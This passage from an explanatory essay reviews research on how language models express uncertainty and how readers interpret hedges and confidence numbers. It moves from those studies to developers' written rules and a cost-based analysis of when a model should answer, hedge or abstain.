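Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence distinguished the two fairly well. Readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap was small for trivia, where GPT-4o's own confidence was somewhat too low.

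The choice of questions may account for some of the readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the set contained more doubtful answers than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were chosen from. A reader who expected GPT-4o's usual accuracy would have been overconfident for that reason alone. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

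In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These phrases strongly affected readers' confidence. Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a statement of confidence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

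The last column of the table comes from a simulation. The researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence, then kept only the replies where phrase and confidence matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 0.65 and "sure" a confidence above 0.75. They chose these cutoffs to give the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. For people reading GPT-3.5's replies, the ECE averaged 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649 over all the cutoffs tried, still better than with ordinary explanations.

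But matching the wording to the model's confidence did not lead to better decisions. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them see which answers were doubtful, but they had no better answer of their own and no way to look one up.

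### How readers interpret "likely"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack. The colleagues who had agreed on the phrase gave him odds ranging from 20:80 to 80:20 when he asked what they had meant.

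Organisations have since defined such phrases numerically, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. Kent proposed that "almost certain" should mean roughly 87% to 99%, but the agencies now reserve it for 95% and above and would call a 90% chance "very likely".

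People who read chatbot answers have no standard scale for interpreting them, and they agree only moderately about which wordings deserve more trust. Steyvers and colleagues compared how pairs of participants varied their confidence across nine combinations of phrase and length. The average correlation was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia.

Differences in how readers interpret words like "likely" matter most near the break-even threshold, the probability above which acting on an answer is worthwhile. Suppose the threshold is 75%. If a model says "likely", a reader who takes this to mean 65% will ignore the answer and one who takes it to mean 80% will act on it, even though both have the same evidence and stakes. Stating a number would remove this disagreement, but it would help them only if the number was accurate.

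### Matching the model's confidence or matching the facts

A phrase can also mislead because it doesn't match the model's own confidence. Researchers call wording faithful if it matches that confidence, and factually calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. The model in the last section gives the same outdated drug dose every time, so stating it firmly is faithful but misleads the nurse. If the hospital finds that only 60% of such firm answers are right and makes the model add "about 60% likely" to them, the wording becomes factually calibrated but is no longer faithful. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is honest should test for faithfulness, but the nurse needs factual calibration.

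Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness in 16 models on ten datasets. They split each response into claims, and a second model rated how decisively the response put each one, from 0 to 1. They measured confidence by how consistently 20 further responses supported the claim. A response with N claims then scores

$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{decisiveness}_n-\text{confidence}_n\right|$$

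The overall score averages this across confidence levels so that the most common level doesn't dominate. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, mostly because they sounded certain regardless of their confidence. Using the best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

Some simple strategies would do better. If a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, always sounding certain scores 0.5, choosing a tone at random scores about 0.67, and always sounding half-sure scores 0.75. (No strategy could score below 0.25 on this assumption. Some of the reported scores are lower, perhaps because the models had no answers at some levels of confidence.)

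The MetaFaith method adds instructions that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On PopQA questions, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Without the description, the instructions raised it to between 0.68 and 0.69, so the examples produced most of the gain. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from a simple request to express uncertainty, which is a good reason to think its wording is better for users. But a model that sounded half-sure about everything would also score 0.75, so the score alone doesn't show that the model hedged the right claims.

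### Learning a model's own vocabulary

A model might use "perhaps" for claims in which it is 90% confident. This would mislead a new user, but an experienced one could learn to read "perhaps" as 90% if the model used it consistently. Liu and Cohan (May 2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets by this more lenient standard of consistent use. For each uncertainty phrase, they averaged the model's answer consistency over the sentences containing it. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase.

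| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, different dataset | Spread between phrases | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Every model's errors were larger when the phrase came from a different dataset. A user who had learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would be off by about 26 percentage points on another.

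Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its confidence was easy to predict because it was nearly the same for every phrase. The standard deviation of the phrases' average confidence was only 8% of the mean (fourth column). Users can therefore learn very little from which phrase the model chooses.

The last column shows how consistently a model's phrases kept the same order across datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most models scored high, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When that category is left out, agreement falls from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but not much from which hedge they choose.

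Liu and Cohan also gave four models instructions like MetaFaith's. The spread between phrases shrank in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. This strengthens the suspicion that such instructions work partly by making models sound moderately unsure about more of what they say.

### Telling users how reliable the system is

A developer could avoid these problems by giving users numbers. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several kinds of number in a study with 272 participants. Their AI system, a conventional classifier rather than a language model, predicted from survey data whether a person in California earned more than $80,000, and was right 80% of the time. Participants saw the same data and made their own predictions about 40 people, with a bonus for accuracy.

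| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| AI prediction and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| AI prediction and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| AI prediction, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%. Only the last two groups beat the participants without AI by a statistically significant margin, so Behzad and colleagues go too far in concluding that any information about performance helps. The study also doesn't establish that case-by-case numbers are better than overall accuracy. The group that saw the AI's confidence scored about three percentage points higher than the group that saw only its overall accuracy, but with about 50 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

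The figure for similar people came from a second, simpler model, which the researchers trained on the classifier's mistakes. They used it to sort people into groups and reported how often the classifier had been right about each group. This figure seems to have helped about as much as the classifier's own confidence, so a developer can give users a helpful number even if the system cannot assess its own reliability.

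Both kinds of number also did some harm. The researchers had chosen the classifier's eight errors so that the number was below 80% for four and above 80% for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw its confidence had about 40% lower odds of accepting a wrong prediction when the number was low, but nearly three times the odds when it was high. A confidence figure with poor discrimination could therefore leave users worse off than no figure.

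Evidence on how much numerical confidence scores help people is mixed, according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*. In one study it cites, showing a model's confidence as a percentage had little effect on how much people relied on the model when they also saw its overall accuracy.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules of an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which instructions from a developer or user can override by implication. "Do not lie" ranks one level higher. A company that asks for short, confident replies in its product might therefore unintentionally stop the model from expressing uncertainty.

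The first draft of the Model Spec, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible, but it isn't enough to decide when a model should decline to answer, because it doesn't include how much better each outcome is than the next.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Anthropic makes this part of honesty, which it treats as close to an absolute rule. On paper, it therefore gives expressing uncertainty more weight than OpenAI does in its guideline. A model can be open about its confidence, and so faithful, without being calibrated.

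Written rules don't show what models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. To serve users, such tests would also need to check how readers interpret the answers, since a model can hedge whenever the rules require it and still leave two people with very different ideas of how sure it is.

### When to give a number, a phrase, a plain answer or none

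The best form of answer depends on what the user can do next and how much an error would cost. Suppose acting on a right answer is worth W, acting on a wrong one costs L, and checking costs k and always reveals the right answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the user should check it when

$$(1-p)(W+L)>k$$

For a student, a right answer might be worth $1, a wrong one might cost $1, and checking might take 10 cents' worth of time. She should check if the chance of error is above 5%. If the model is right at least 95% of the time on such questions, a plain answer is best for her, because a hedge would only make her waste time checking. If the model is right less often, a word like "probably" is enough, as long as it gets her to check. She doesn't need to know whether it means 70% or 85%, because she should check in either case.

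A probability is more useful than a phrase like "likely" when people with different stakes use the same system. A developer can't know whether an answer is for a pub quiz or a newspaper article, but each user can compare a probability with her own threshold. This works only if someone has checked the probabilities against actual results on similar questions. An unchecked number may be worse than a phrase, because it looks more precise than it is. If the developer has reliable numbers, an answer can include both, as in "likely, about 70%", so readers don't have to guess what "likely" means.

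In a hospital, the stakes may be too high for a claim to know, a probability or a bet to replace a check. If the difference between acting on a right dose and a wrong one is worth $10,000, and a pharmacist can check the dose for $5, she should check it unless the chance of error is below one in 2,000. The hospital would need thousands of past answers that the model gave with 99.95% confidence to show that such answers are that reliable. Until then, a citation to the guideline the model used would help her more than the percentage, because it makes the dose quicker to check.

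Abstention makes most sense when the user can't check an answer and is likely to act on it. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments couldn't check, but they had to choose an answer, so even a doubtful suggestion was better than none. A patient at home wondering whether to double a dose can call a doctor before doing anything, so a model that isn't sure enough should tell him to do that. A specialist with the same question might prefer the model's best guess and its probability, because she can weigh it against what she knows.

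The people who decide how readily a model answers are often not the ones harmed by its errors. A developer has a reason to make its model answer too often if it loses customers when the model says "I don't know" but loses nothing when they act on a wrong answer. Fear of lawsuits can give a developer that earns little from each right answer a reason to make the model decline too often. When a model gives a wrong dose, most of the harm falls on the patient, who may never see the answer or its probability. A hospital that sets a minimum confidence for such answers should therefore base it on how much an error would harm the patient, not on what the hospital or the developer would lose.
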